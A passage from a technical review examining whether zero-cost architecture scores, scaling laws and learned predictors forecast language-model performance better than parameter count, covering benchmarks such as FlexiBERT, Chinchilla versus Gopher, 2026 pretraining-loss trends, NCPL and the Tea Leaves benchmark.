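LPZero needs trained models to choose its formula, and ZeroLM's main method needs them to choose α. Both take these models from the same benchmark that is later used to test the score. A sample of fifty architectures is a tenth of the FlexiBERT models or a quarter of the GPT-2 models. If the program draws a new sample for each test, it could eventually use all of them.

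Choosing the best of many formulas also favors lucky ones. Suppose 1,000 formulas all have a true rho of 0.65. If their errors were independent, the best measured value on 50 models would be about 0.85. Evolved formulas resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, Dong and colleagues report a rho of 0.865 in a test of how many operations a formula should use, while the final FlexiBERT formula has a rho of 0.748 on all 500 models. If both figures are for FlexiBERT, much of the difference may be due to luck.

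ZeroLM has less room to overfit because it tunes only one number, α. Chen's team also found that the attention and feed-forward parts of the score each beat parameter count on FlexiBERT before any weighting. On the GPT-2 benchmark, however, only a narrow range of α works well, so the tuning matters more there.

EZNAS, a formula evolved for image networks, does not consistently beat parameter count when applied to language models. On FlexiBERT its tau is 0.48, slightly above parameter count's, but on the GPT-2 benchmark its tau is 0.44 to 0.49, far below that of non-embedding parameter count.

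A score's lead over parameter count can also shrink when the task changes. Chen and colleagues ranked 1,000 smaller networks cut out of a trained BERT model. For accuracy on a sentiment task, ZeroLM had a tau of 0.728, compared with 0.662 for parameter count. On a question-answer matching task, the figures were 0.456 and 0.444.

### How much could chance explain?

Each benchmark is a sample of its search space, and a different sample would give a different tau. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the standard error is about 0.022 for a tau of 0.5 on 500 models and about 0.012 for a tau of 0.85 on 200 models.

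Those errors can't be compared directly with the gap between two scores, because both scores rank the same models. A sample that happens to be easy for one is usually easy for the other, so part of the error cancels when the two are compared. How much cancels can't be calculated from the published values of tau, so the table gives each lead over parameter count in standard errors, first assuming the errors are uncorrelated and then assuming a correlation of 0.8. For the GPT-2 benchmark, the comparison is with non-embedding parameter count.

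| Comparison | Lead in tau | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention confidence, FlexiBERT | 0.021 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| LPZero, FlexiBERT | 0.057 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| ZeroLM, FlexiBERT | 0.078 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| ZeroLM, GPT-2 | 0.024 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| LPZero, GPT-2 | 0.039 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

A lead usually has to be at least about two standard errors to rule out chance. Attention confidence falls short of that, and ZeroLM's lead on the GPT-2 benchmark may or may not reach it.

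A paired bootstrap would show how uncertain the lead is without assuming a value for the correlation between the two predictors' taus. The researcher draws 200 models at random from the 200 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates both taus on the same draw so that the sampling error they share cancels in the difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives a range for the true lead. If that range includes zero, the benchmark results don't establish which predictor is better.

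The method corrects only for the choice of models, not for a formula tuned on the benchmark or for differences between two versions of the code.

### Winning overall without helping at equal size

A score can also have a genuinely higher tau than parameter count and still be no use to a designer with a fixed budget. Here are eight invented models in four pairs of nearly equal size:

| Model | Parameters (non-embedding) | Score | Loss |
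| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20.0 million | 1.3 | 3.70 |
| B | 20.5 million | 1.1 | 3.72 |
| C | 40 million | 2.4 | 3.50 |
| D | 41 million | 2.2 | 3.52 |
| E | 80 million | 4.1 | 3.31 |
| F | 82 million | 4.3 | 3.33 |
| G | 160 million | 8.3 | 3.14 |
| H | 164 million | 8.1 | 3.12 |

The models form 28 pairs. In 24 of them the sizes are far apart, and both predictors rank all 24 correctly. Of the four close pairs, parameter count ranks one correctly (G and H) and the score ranks two correctly (A and B, C and D). The score's tau is therefore (26 − 2)/28 = 0.86, and parameter count's is (25 − 3)/28 = 0.79.

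The score clearly beats parameter count, but only because parameter count happened to do worse than chance on the four pairs of models that are nearly equal in size. The score ranks two of those pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so its tau there is zero, the same as random guessing would average.

Wang ran the best available test at nearly equal size. The search could build a 12-layer model from two kinds of block, each with six feed-forward widths, as long as the total stayed below 15.7 million parameters. Wang ran it with different scores as the target, then trained each chosen model to imitate a larger BERT model:

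| Target of the search | Parameters | Average GLUE score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic diversity | 15.6 million | 78.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 15.6 million | 78.9 |
| Head confidence | 15.6 million | 80.2 |
| Parameter count | 15.7 million | 80.3 |
| Component count alone | 15.6 million | 80.8 |
| W-PCA | 15.6 million | 81.4 |

Three of the older scores did no better than parameter count, even though parameter count can do little here except pick a model close to the limit. W-PCA beat parameter count by 1.1 points and averaged 81.5 over three runs. This is probably the most useful evidence for any of the three new scores, because W-PCA's lead can't come from choosing a larger model.

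This comparison still covers only one search space and one size limit. The three runs for parameter count have zero spread, presumably because Wang trained the chosen architecture once and reused the result. That leaves the training noise in the baseline unknown. Many architectures also fit just under the size limit, so training several of them and averaging the results would give a fairer baseline.

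Wang also used W-PCA to redesign OPT and LLaMA models with 1.3 billion to 3 billion parameters, without making them larger. On DollyEval, a test of instruction following, GPT-4's ratings of the smallest model rose from 60.7 to 62.0, and its ratings of the largest rose from 74.0 to 75.1. But the comparison doesn't include other models of the same size that someone using parameter count might have picked.

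### Regret

Regret is the difference between the result of the model a predictor chooses and the best result available within the same limits. It measures only that choice, not the predictor's whole ranking.

Dong and colleagues list GLUE results for each score on FlexiBERT, apparently for the model that the score ranks first:

| Score | Tau | GLUE score of its choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LPZero | 0.511 | 76.57 |
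| Synaptic diversity | 0.021 | 76.43 |
| LogSynflow | 0.334 | 76.31 |
| Parameter count | 0.454 | 76.01 |
| SNIP | 0.119 | 76.01 |
| Attention confidence | 0.475 | 72.21 |
| Activation distance | 0.081 | 65.51 |

Attention confidence has a slightly higher tau than parameter count, but the model selected with it is almost four points worse. Synaptic diversity has a tau close to zero, but the model selected with it is the second best. SNIP and parameter count have identical results on every task, so both probably led to the same model. The model selected with LPZero is 0.56 points better than the one selected with parameter count, a small difference for models that each had one round of further training.

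A single choice is a noisy measure, so synaptic diversity's result may be luck. Averaging the regret over many random subsets of the benchmark, or over several size limits, would be less noisy. In the invented example, with limits just above each pair, parameter count has an average regret of 0.015 in loss, and the score has 0.010, which is the same as choosing by coin toss.

Results at larger sizes are mixed. Chen and colleagues used ZeroLM to choose smaller versions of a trained LLaMA model with about 7 billion parameters. Two searches with different settings found models that averaged 63.4 and 65.4 percent accuracy on eight reasoning tasks. A model of similar size chosen by a simple rule scored 64.7 percent, and one from a 36-hour search that measured actual accuracy scored 65.8 percent. ZeroLM's searches took about 25 minutes, but only one of them beat the simple rule.

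### Scores from 2026

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, propose SWAP, a score based on how the units of an untrained network respond to a batch of inputs. Each unit has a pattern that records whether its output is positive, negative or zero on each input, and the score is the number of different patterns. If four units respond to three inputs with the patterns + + −, + − −, + + − and − + +, the score is 3, because the first and third units match.

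SWAP has a rho of 0.71 with GLUE results on the 500 FlexiBERT models, which is above all three published figures for parameter count but below LPZero's 0.748 and ZeroLM's 0.765. SWAP's maximum value grows with the number of layers and the feed-forward width, since more units can produce more patterns. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that scores of this kind tend to favour larger models. When they use SWAP in a search, they multiply it by a bell-shaped function of parameter count to steer the search towards a chosen model size.

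*TraceNAS* (2026) compares several scores on 70 pruned versions of trained language models. The best score depends on what it is used to predict. Gradient norm and synaptic saliency rank the models well by perplexity, but Pruner-Zero correlates most strongly with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

For image networks, Yang and colleagues combined five existing measures, including parameter count, by averaging the logarithms of their ranks. The combination still didn't beat parameter count when only layer widths varied. They then trained about 6 percent of the networks for a few passes through the data and used the early learning curves to correct the ranking. This raised rho to 0.894, clearly above parameter count's, and took about 1 percent of the compute of full training. The same method worked poorly on the recurrent language networks in NAS-Bench-NLP.

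### What a fair test would require

A convincing test of a new score would have five parts:

1. **The best available count as the baseline.** On the GPT-2 benchmark, switching from total to non-embedding parameters raises tau by 0.265, almost seven times LPZero's lead. A better count might close the gap on FlexiBERT too. ZeroLM should also face simple formulas based on depth and width, since it is nearly one itself.
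2. **A comparison at equal size.** Researchers could sort the models into narrow bands, with the largest in each band at most 10 percent bigger than the smallest, and calculate tau within each one. Every predictor will do worse in such a narrow range, so the score has to beat zero and the baseline, not its own overall tau. With too few models for bands, a partial correlation that allows for size is the next best choice.
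3. **Regret at several size limits.** The baselines should include a random choice among the models just under each limit.
4. **A search space that the score's developers haven't used.** They should fix the formula, the weighting, the input text and the code before they see any results from it.
5. **A paired bootstrap for every lead.** The same draws should provide ranges for tau within size bands and for regret.

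Every part except the fourth could use the 700 existing models in the two benchmarks, so no new training would be needed for those parts. The larger search spaces in HW-GPT-Bench could provide a first version of the fourth part, but their perplexities come from shared weights, so a final test should use separately trained models.

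## When does size mislead about models trained differently or not yet trained?

A designer who ranks candidate models under one recipe keeps the training text and training method constant, but a forecaster usually can't. Two published models may differ in data, training method and year as well as size, and parameter count doesn't reflect those other differences. It also doesn't reflect the other ways next year's models will differ from this year's, which nobody has recorded yet.

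### Gopher and Chinchilla

The best-known case of parameter count misleading involves two DeepMind language models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their scaling law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both took about the same computation to train, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of language tasks. The 2020 scaling law predicted that Gopher's loss would be about 10 percent lower than Chinchilla's.

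The two-variable law, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, gets the order right:

| Model | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's size gives it an advantage of 0.031, but Chinchilla's extra text is worth 0.057, so the data term decides. (The formula C ≈ 6ND gives Chinchilla about 17 percent more computation. That isn't the reason it wins, because spending another 17 percent on text for Gopher would lower its predicted loss only to 1.99.)

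According to the same law, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, 31 times as many as Chinchilla has. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the law's constants aren't precise enough and the model would be far larger than any used to fit the law. But it shows how little adding parameters helps once too little training text causes most of the avoidable loss.

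### What else predicts task scores?

Adding the number of training tokens repairs the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla. To find out whether size and tokens are enough in general, Liu and colleagues collected 92 open models for *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. The models came out between 2019 and 2024 and have from 11 million to 110 billion total parameters. The researchers predicted each model's results on 12 benchmarks, first from N and D alone and then with three further kinds of information:

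- **Architecture:** the number of layers, the widths, and details such as the type of normalization and the way the model encodes word positions.
- **Training data:** the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text, and the share in English.
- **The model's own output:** what kind of text it produces when it has nothing to respond to.

The last kind is a workaround for cases where developers don't publish their training data. A model generating text without a prompt should produce different kinds of text in roughly the proportions it saw in training. Liu's team sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model and had another language model sort them into categories. For models whose training data were known, the share of web text in the samples correlated at 0.92 with the share in the training data.

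For the predictions they used decision trees, which split models into groups by their features instead of fitting one smooth curve. They tested the trees on models left out of the fit. These are the average errors on five of the benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Simple formula with N and D | Trees with N and D | Trees with all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
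| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, with five examples) | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 percent. So size and data provide most of the information, but even with all the features, forecasts of a model's programming score are off by seven points on average.

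On MMLU, replacing the simple formula with trees helped far more than adding features did. One likely reason is that small models score near chance and larger ones then improve quickly, a pattern that a simple formula can't fit. The trees may also have picked up on model families. Members of a family often train on the same number of tokens, so D can help identify the family, and a tree fitted to one member can predict another's score well. If so, size and data would predict the scores of a completely new family less accurately than the table suggests.

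Most of the useful extra information was about data. Models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their training text did better at programming but worse on several language benchmarks, and 15 to 25 percent seemed a reasonable compromise. Architecture choices unrelated to scale had small effects. After Liu's team corrected for the tendency of noisy results to look large, three popular choices were each associated with gains of about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

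These associations come from models that other people chose to build and release, and a developer who mixes data well probably does other things well too. As a check, the team trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixes, for 10 billion tokens each, and the results mostly agreed with the findings about code and web text.

The trees can't usefully predict the score of a model larger than any in their training data. A decision tree groups it with the largest models in that data and predicts much the same score, however much larger it is. Liu's team says the method is for models within the observed range. Forecasting the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet requires a formula that extrapolates beyond the data.

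### How far does a law fitted to small runs reach?

Hoffmann's formula can extrapolate beyond the data it was fitted to, but not very reliably. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests it on the training runs it was derived from. When the researchers fitted it to all the runs, it described even the largest ones well. They then fitted it only to the low-compute runs and used it to predict the rest, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap in compute grew.

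The shape of the formula is therefore flexible enough to describe the large runs, but small runs don't determine its constants well enough. For instance, E matters little when the avoidable loss is large, so a fit to small models can get E somewhat wrong and still match their losses closely. The same error matters more for a large model, because E is nearly its whole loss.

A loss forecast that is off by 1 percent can mislead a developer about the required computation by a factor of two. In the calculation above, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is only 0.157. Under the corrected law, reducing the total loss from that point by 0.02, or about 1 percent, takes about twice the computation, even with the best split between model size and training text.

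The noisy quadratic system is an attempt to do better by imitating the training process. It treats learning as an endless list of independent things to learn, in order of importance. The *n*th item adds P/n^p to the loss until the model learns it. A model with N parameters can learn only the first N items. After K training steps with a batch size of B, the predicted loss is

L = E + Σₙ₍>N₎ P/n^p + Σₙ₍≤N₎ (P/n^p) × (1 − γQ/n^q)^(2K) + noise

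where γ is the learning rate, and E, P, p, Q and q are among the constants to fit.

The first sum covers items beyond the model's capacity. It shrinks roughly as 1/N^(p−1), so it corresponds to the size term in Hoffmann's law. The second sum covers items the model could learn but hasn't finished learning. Suppose each step removes 1 percent of the error on an important item. After 100 steps, 0.99^200 = 13 percent of that item's contribution remains. If each step removes only 0.01 percent of the error on a less important item, 98 percent of its contribution remains. Early training therefore mainly reduces error on the important items, and progress slows as only the less important ones remain.

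The main addition is the noise term. Each training step uses a limited batch of text to estimate the right direction in which to adjust the weights, and errors in the estimate partly undo what the model has learned. A larger batch size B makes the estimates more accurate and so shrinks this term. Hoffmann's law can't represent the effect because it includes the total number of training tokens but not how they are divided into batches. For small batches, the system also needs a correction for layer normalization, a standard component that in effect lowers the learning rate as the weights grow.

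The researchers compared the two formulas on models similar to the Pythia family, with up to 2 billion parameters. They fitted both to small runs and tested them on held-out runs, so the newer formula's additional constants gave it no automatic advantage. The newer formula predicted the held-out losses more accurately, for runs that used up to 1,000 times as much computation as the fitted ones. It also predicted how the loss changes with batch size when N and D stay fixed.

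A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but it started from very small compute budgets. The largest in the experiment was 6 × 10^19 operations, and Gopher used about 8,000 times that. All the runs also came from one model family trained with one recipe, so a better formula for the effects of scale can't predict what happens when the recipe changes.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

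OpenAI has since published figures for models whose training recipe clearly did change. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures give the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Each model was measured after pretraining on text and before any later training.

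GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, was the first to produce major results in mathematics.

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the loss record. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. That multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

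The loss also fell less steadily during the slow period than a straight line implies. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls in all the years before the break. After that it hardly moved. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, and that the loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. So "seven times faster" partly reflects the end of a plateau.

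Some of the plateau could be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this change. If the new tokenizer needs 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Without a correction, this would hide progress between those two models. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

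### What the break means for forecasts based on scale

A forecast that keeps the recipe fixed can't produce a curve like this one unless scale increases very suddenly. Under any of the scaling laws, multiplying the size by the same factor every year reduces loss by less each time, so the curve should flatten.

Under the 2020 exponent of 0.076, lowering the loss from 0.90 by 0.022 takes roughly 1.4 times as many parameters, and lowering it by 0.156 takes roughly 12 times as many. With an exponent of 0.040, which Ajroldi's law gives for a fairly large model with little training text, the same drops take roughly 1.9 and 117 times as many. Both exponents come from ordinary text and much smaller models, so the losses of OpenAI's models on code may follow a different slope. Even so, extending the 2023 to 2025 trend by adding a little scale each year would have given a badly wrong prediction for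 2026.

It is less clear that the scaling laws themselves failed. According to the forum user gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved those problems, it could put two years of research improvements into one model and use computing power that it had been unable to use before. On this account, the true scale jumped as the recipe improved, and a forecaster who knew N and D for each model might have predicted a good part of the fall.

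We can't tell from the published record whether scale or the training recipe explains the break. OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and as Raschka points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), training computation would be more informative. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones when plotted against computation, scale explains the break, but if they lie well below that curve, the recipe explains it.

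Other evidence also suggests that a training recipe can matter as much as a large increase in scale. Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. This is one company's comparison with one rival, but if it holds, a forecast whose constants came from the less efficient recipe would overestimate the computation Magic's recipe needs for that performance by a factor of about 50.

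One remedy is to add the year to the formula. *Algorithmic progress in language models* does this by extending scaling laws with a term for improvements in method. It estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 2 to 22 months, and that growth in computation contributed more to progress than better methods did. The range of halving times is too wide for forecasting, because over three years the required computation could fall by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 260,000.

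Testing the new recipe on small models doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some improvements help more at larger scales. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10 percent of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations, but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

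### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss can mislead about a finished model. Developers now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now chief science officer at Anthropic, argues that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning.

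Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The effect extends beyond one company. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, then used that loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would have happened with no improvement in pretraining loss.

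The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about three times Ivanov's yearly figure, although the models came out less than a year apart. That makes sense, because o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, while Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models. On three of its four measures, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as fast afterwards. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers.

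OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. Techkoll reports that the capability indices showed no matching change in trend when the loss started to fall quickly in 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, and that this ability and the loss have improved at different times.

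### When size is still a good first guess

Size remains useful for comparing models from the same family, with the same recipe and known training data. The amounts of text don't have to be exactly equal. The corrected two-variable law gives an idea of how unequal they must be before size picks the wrong model. Suppose one model has 1 billion parameters and another has 500 million. The smaller one needs this much text to reach the same loss:

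| Tokens for the 1-billion model | Tokens for the 500-million model to match it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion | 48 billion | 2.4 |
| 100 billion | 640 billion | 6.4 |
| 300 billion | 12 trillion | 39 |
| 1 trillion | no amount is enough | none |

When two models are trained on little text, the smaller one can outperform the larger if it is trained on modestly more. As both are trained on more text, the data term shrinks, until extra data can no longer make up for the smaller model's size. The exact ratios in the lower rows are doubtful because they extend the law well beyond the training runs used to fit it, but any law with separate size and data terms behaves this way. Size is therefore a more reliable guide among heavily trained small models than it was between Gopher and Chinchilla.

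The table also assumes training text of the same quality. Models with identical architectures can still differ clearly in loss, as Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B and the copy retrained by Bian and colleagues did. A forecaster comparing models from different companies should therefore look up their training data before drawing any conclusion from the parameter counts.

The safest forecast for a model that hasn't been trained yet starts from several smaller models trained with the recipe the developer will use. The largest should be as close to the target model's size as the budget allows. If the recipe changes, the old constants no longer apply, and the developer needs new runs to refit them.

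## Can predictors trained on past runs beat a law based on size and data?

Researchers can avoid refitting a law for every new recipe by training a predictor on the logs of runs that used many recipes. The predictor can then learn how the recipe affects the loss. One such predictor has forecast the losses of larger models more accurately than a law based on model size and data. But most of its advantage seems to come from taking the training settings into account, so its accuracy is little evidence about the effect of architecture.

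### Predicting the error that the law leaves

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, call their predictor NCPL. It starts from the law that Hoffmann's team used, which gives the same forecast for every run with the same N and D, however well or badly tuned. NCPL then learns a correction:

1. Group the past runs by N (here the non-embedding count) and D. Keep the run with the lowest final loss in each group, and fit the law to those runs.
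2. Subtract the law's forecast from the actual loss of every run. The difference is the residual.
3. List each run's full configuration: the project it came from, its size, layers, heads, width and training tokens, and its optimizer, learning rate, batch size and other training settings.
4. Fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to predict the residual from the list. A small added network turns each number into a vector, so the model doesn't have to read it digit by digit.
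5. To forecast a new run, add the predicted residual to the law's forecast.

One run in the data has 268 million parameters, 25 billion training tokens and a residual of 0.0235. If the law gave 2.80 for that size and amount of text, a perfect correction would raise the forecast to 2.8235.

The runs come from two public projects. Marin compared optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, and tried many settings for each. StepLaw used one optimizer, AdamW, and varied the learning rate and batch size. Zhang and colleagues trained NCPL on 3,225 runs with models below 430 million parameters. They tested it on 1,109 runs with larger models, up to 1.2 billion parameters. Some of these test runs used ten times as much computation as any run NCPL was trained on.

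The table gives the mean absolute error in loss on the larger models, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses:

| Predictor | Marin, error | Marin, rho | StepLaw, error | StepLaw, rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law in N and D | 0.0240 | 0.77 | 0.0440 | 0.91 |
| Separate law for each optimizer | 0.0211 | 0.81 | one optimizer only | one optimizer only |
| XGBoost | 0.0325 | 0.92 | 0.0246 | 0.99 |
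| NCPL | 0.0168 | 0.93 | 0.0223 | 0.98 |
| NCPL without the law | 0.1503 | 0.93 | 0.0988 | 0.96 |

NCPL's error is 30 percent lower than the law's on Marin and 49 percent lower on StepLaw. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, nearly matches NCPL on StepLaw but does worse than the law on Marin, probably because trees can't extrapolate to larger models.

XGBoost's loss estimates for the Marin runs are less accurate than the law's, but it ranks the runs better, with a rho of 0.92 against 0.77. That makes it the better predictor for choosing among those runs.

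The last row of the table shows how much NCPL depends on the law. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model to predict the loss directly, its error on the larger Marin models rose ninefold, to six times the law's error, but its rho hardly changed. So the law provides the general level of loss at sizes beyond the training data, and the language model provides most of the information about which runs do better or worse than that.

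The law's errors therefore also carry over into NCPL's predictions. At the largest StepLaw size, 1.07 billion parameters, the law's forecasts were too high, and NCPL's corrections sometimes raised them further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the plain law's forecasts become less accurate the further they extrapolate in computation, so this problem could be worse for much larger models.

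### Where does the improvement come from?

The comparison puts the law at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the best run at each N and D, then tested it on all the runs, including badly tuned ones. Suppose five runs with the same N and D end with losses of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.05 and 3.12. A law that passes through the best run predicts 3.00 for all five, with an average error of 0.040. Predicting 3.02 for all five lowers the average error to 0.032 without using any information about how the runs differ.

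Even so, adding a constant to the law might not have matched NCPL. On Marin, the law's average error was 0.057 for held-out small models but 0.024 for the larger ones, perhaps because the larger runs used better settings. If the small models' losses were nearly all above the law's forecasts, adding 0.057 to every forecast would leave those for the larger models about 0.03 too high on average.

Much of the gain must instead come from the settings themselves. Fitting a separate law for each optimizer closes 40 percent of the gap between the plain law and NCPL on Marin. On StepLaw, the learning rate and batch size are the only training settings that vary, so they presumably account for most of the gain. NCPL also learned some interactions between settings. For example, it correctly predicted that strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, would improve results with the Lion optimizer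 and worsen them with AdamW.

A designer who trains every candidate with the same well-tuned recipe has much less of this variation to predict. NCPL's inputs include the number of layers, the width and the number of heads, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much those inputs help, and neither project set out to compare model shapes. The logs cover only two training datasets and include no mixture-of-experts models or models with linear attention (a substitute for standard attention that needs less compute). The team doesn't expect NCPL to work on an entirely new architecture without further training on runs that use it.

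The test also leaves out failures. Zhang and colleagues removed unfinished and unstable runs, and any run whose loss was more than 0.3 above the best at the same N and D. NCPL's results therefore don't show whether it can predict when an architecture will fail to train.

Choosing training settings is a more natural use for NCPL. For models outside its training data, the learning rates and batch sizes selected with NCPL were about as good as those from a simple power-law rule fitted for that purpose. Its suggested learning rates tended to be higher for the models furthest from its training range, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on small models.

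### Forecasting from the start of a run

Another kind of predictor makes its forecast after training has begun. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tea Leaves, a benchmark built from 682 real training runs. A predictor receives the first 20 percent of a run's curve, the run's configuration, a description of the experiment and parts of the training code. It then forecasts eight later points on the curve.

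The benchmark measures skill relative to a forecast that repeats the last observed value. For each run, Zhao and colleagues divide the predictor's error by that forecast's error. They then subtract the geometric mean of these ratios from 1. With ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 on two runs, the geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the skill is 0.6. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that only matches the repeated-value forecast scores 0.

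Of the 682 runs, 300 have loss curves from pretraining or fine-tuning in well-documented projects. Among the language models given all the information, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on these runs, with a skill of 0.66. LC-PFN, a network trained on artificial curves that takes only the loss curve as input, reached 0.62. On the runs that both could forecast, the 95 percent interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.08, so the lead could be due to chance.

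The extra information had mixed effects:

| Language model | Curve only | Curve and configuration | Curve, configuration, description and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Removing the configuration changed the skill of the strongest models by less than 0.02. Claude Opus 5 with only the curve had the best result of all, and the only language-model result clearly better than LC-PFN's. By the time a run is 20 percent complete, its curve apparently contains most of the information the configuration could provide about its future loss.

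The exception is when the start of the curve is misleading. In pretraining runs where the learning rate was still warming up for at least half of the observed part, the full information cut Claude Opus 5's error by 36 percent. It raised the error by 32 percent in the other pretraining runs.

When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the configuration, description and code of another run from the same source, instead of those of the run it was predicting, its error stayed about the same. The text seems to help mainly by indicating what kind of run is being predicted.

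A separate experiment tested whether language models can use a description of a specific training change to predict its effect. The team trained 72 models with 124 million parameters each, and in half of them the code stopped updating the embeddings from step 150. That step came after the observed part of the run, so the curves didn't show the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this change, but so would a rule that always picks the unmodified run. GPT-5.6 Sol's numerical forecast is better evidence. It predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

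A forecast is most useful to a designer before any training. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol none of the loss curve, it estimated the final loss poorly, with errors about a third larger than those from repeating the loss at 20 percent of the run. But it ranked runs fairly well, with a rho of 0.61 to 0.82 between predicted and actual final losses in five groups of 20 runs. Many of the sweeps varied model size, so parameter count alone or a law based on size and data might have ranked the runs equally well, but the comparison doesn't include either.

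Some evidence suggests that the effect of size is the easiest for a language model to predict. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol was given records of similar past experiments and had to choose which of several values of one setting would give the lowest loss. It was right on all 15 questions about depth or model size but only 51 percent of the 45 questions about learning rate. Always choosing the largest model might do as well on the 15 size questions.

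### Do the past runs have to be similar?

Tea Leaves also tests predictors that learn from earlier runs, including a version of NCPL that Zhao and colleagues retrained. They controlled how similar those earlier runs could be to the test runs. A sweep here is a family of runs that differ in values such as learning rate, size or random seed. These are the skills on the 300 loss curves, with and without runs from the same sweep in the training data:

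| Predictor | Same sweep included | Same sweep removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the five most similar past curves | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Retrained NCPL | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Average shape of all past curves | 0.73 | 0.50 |
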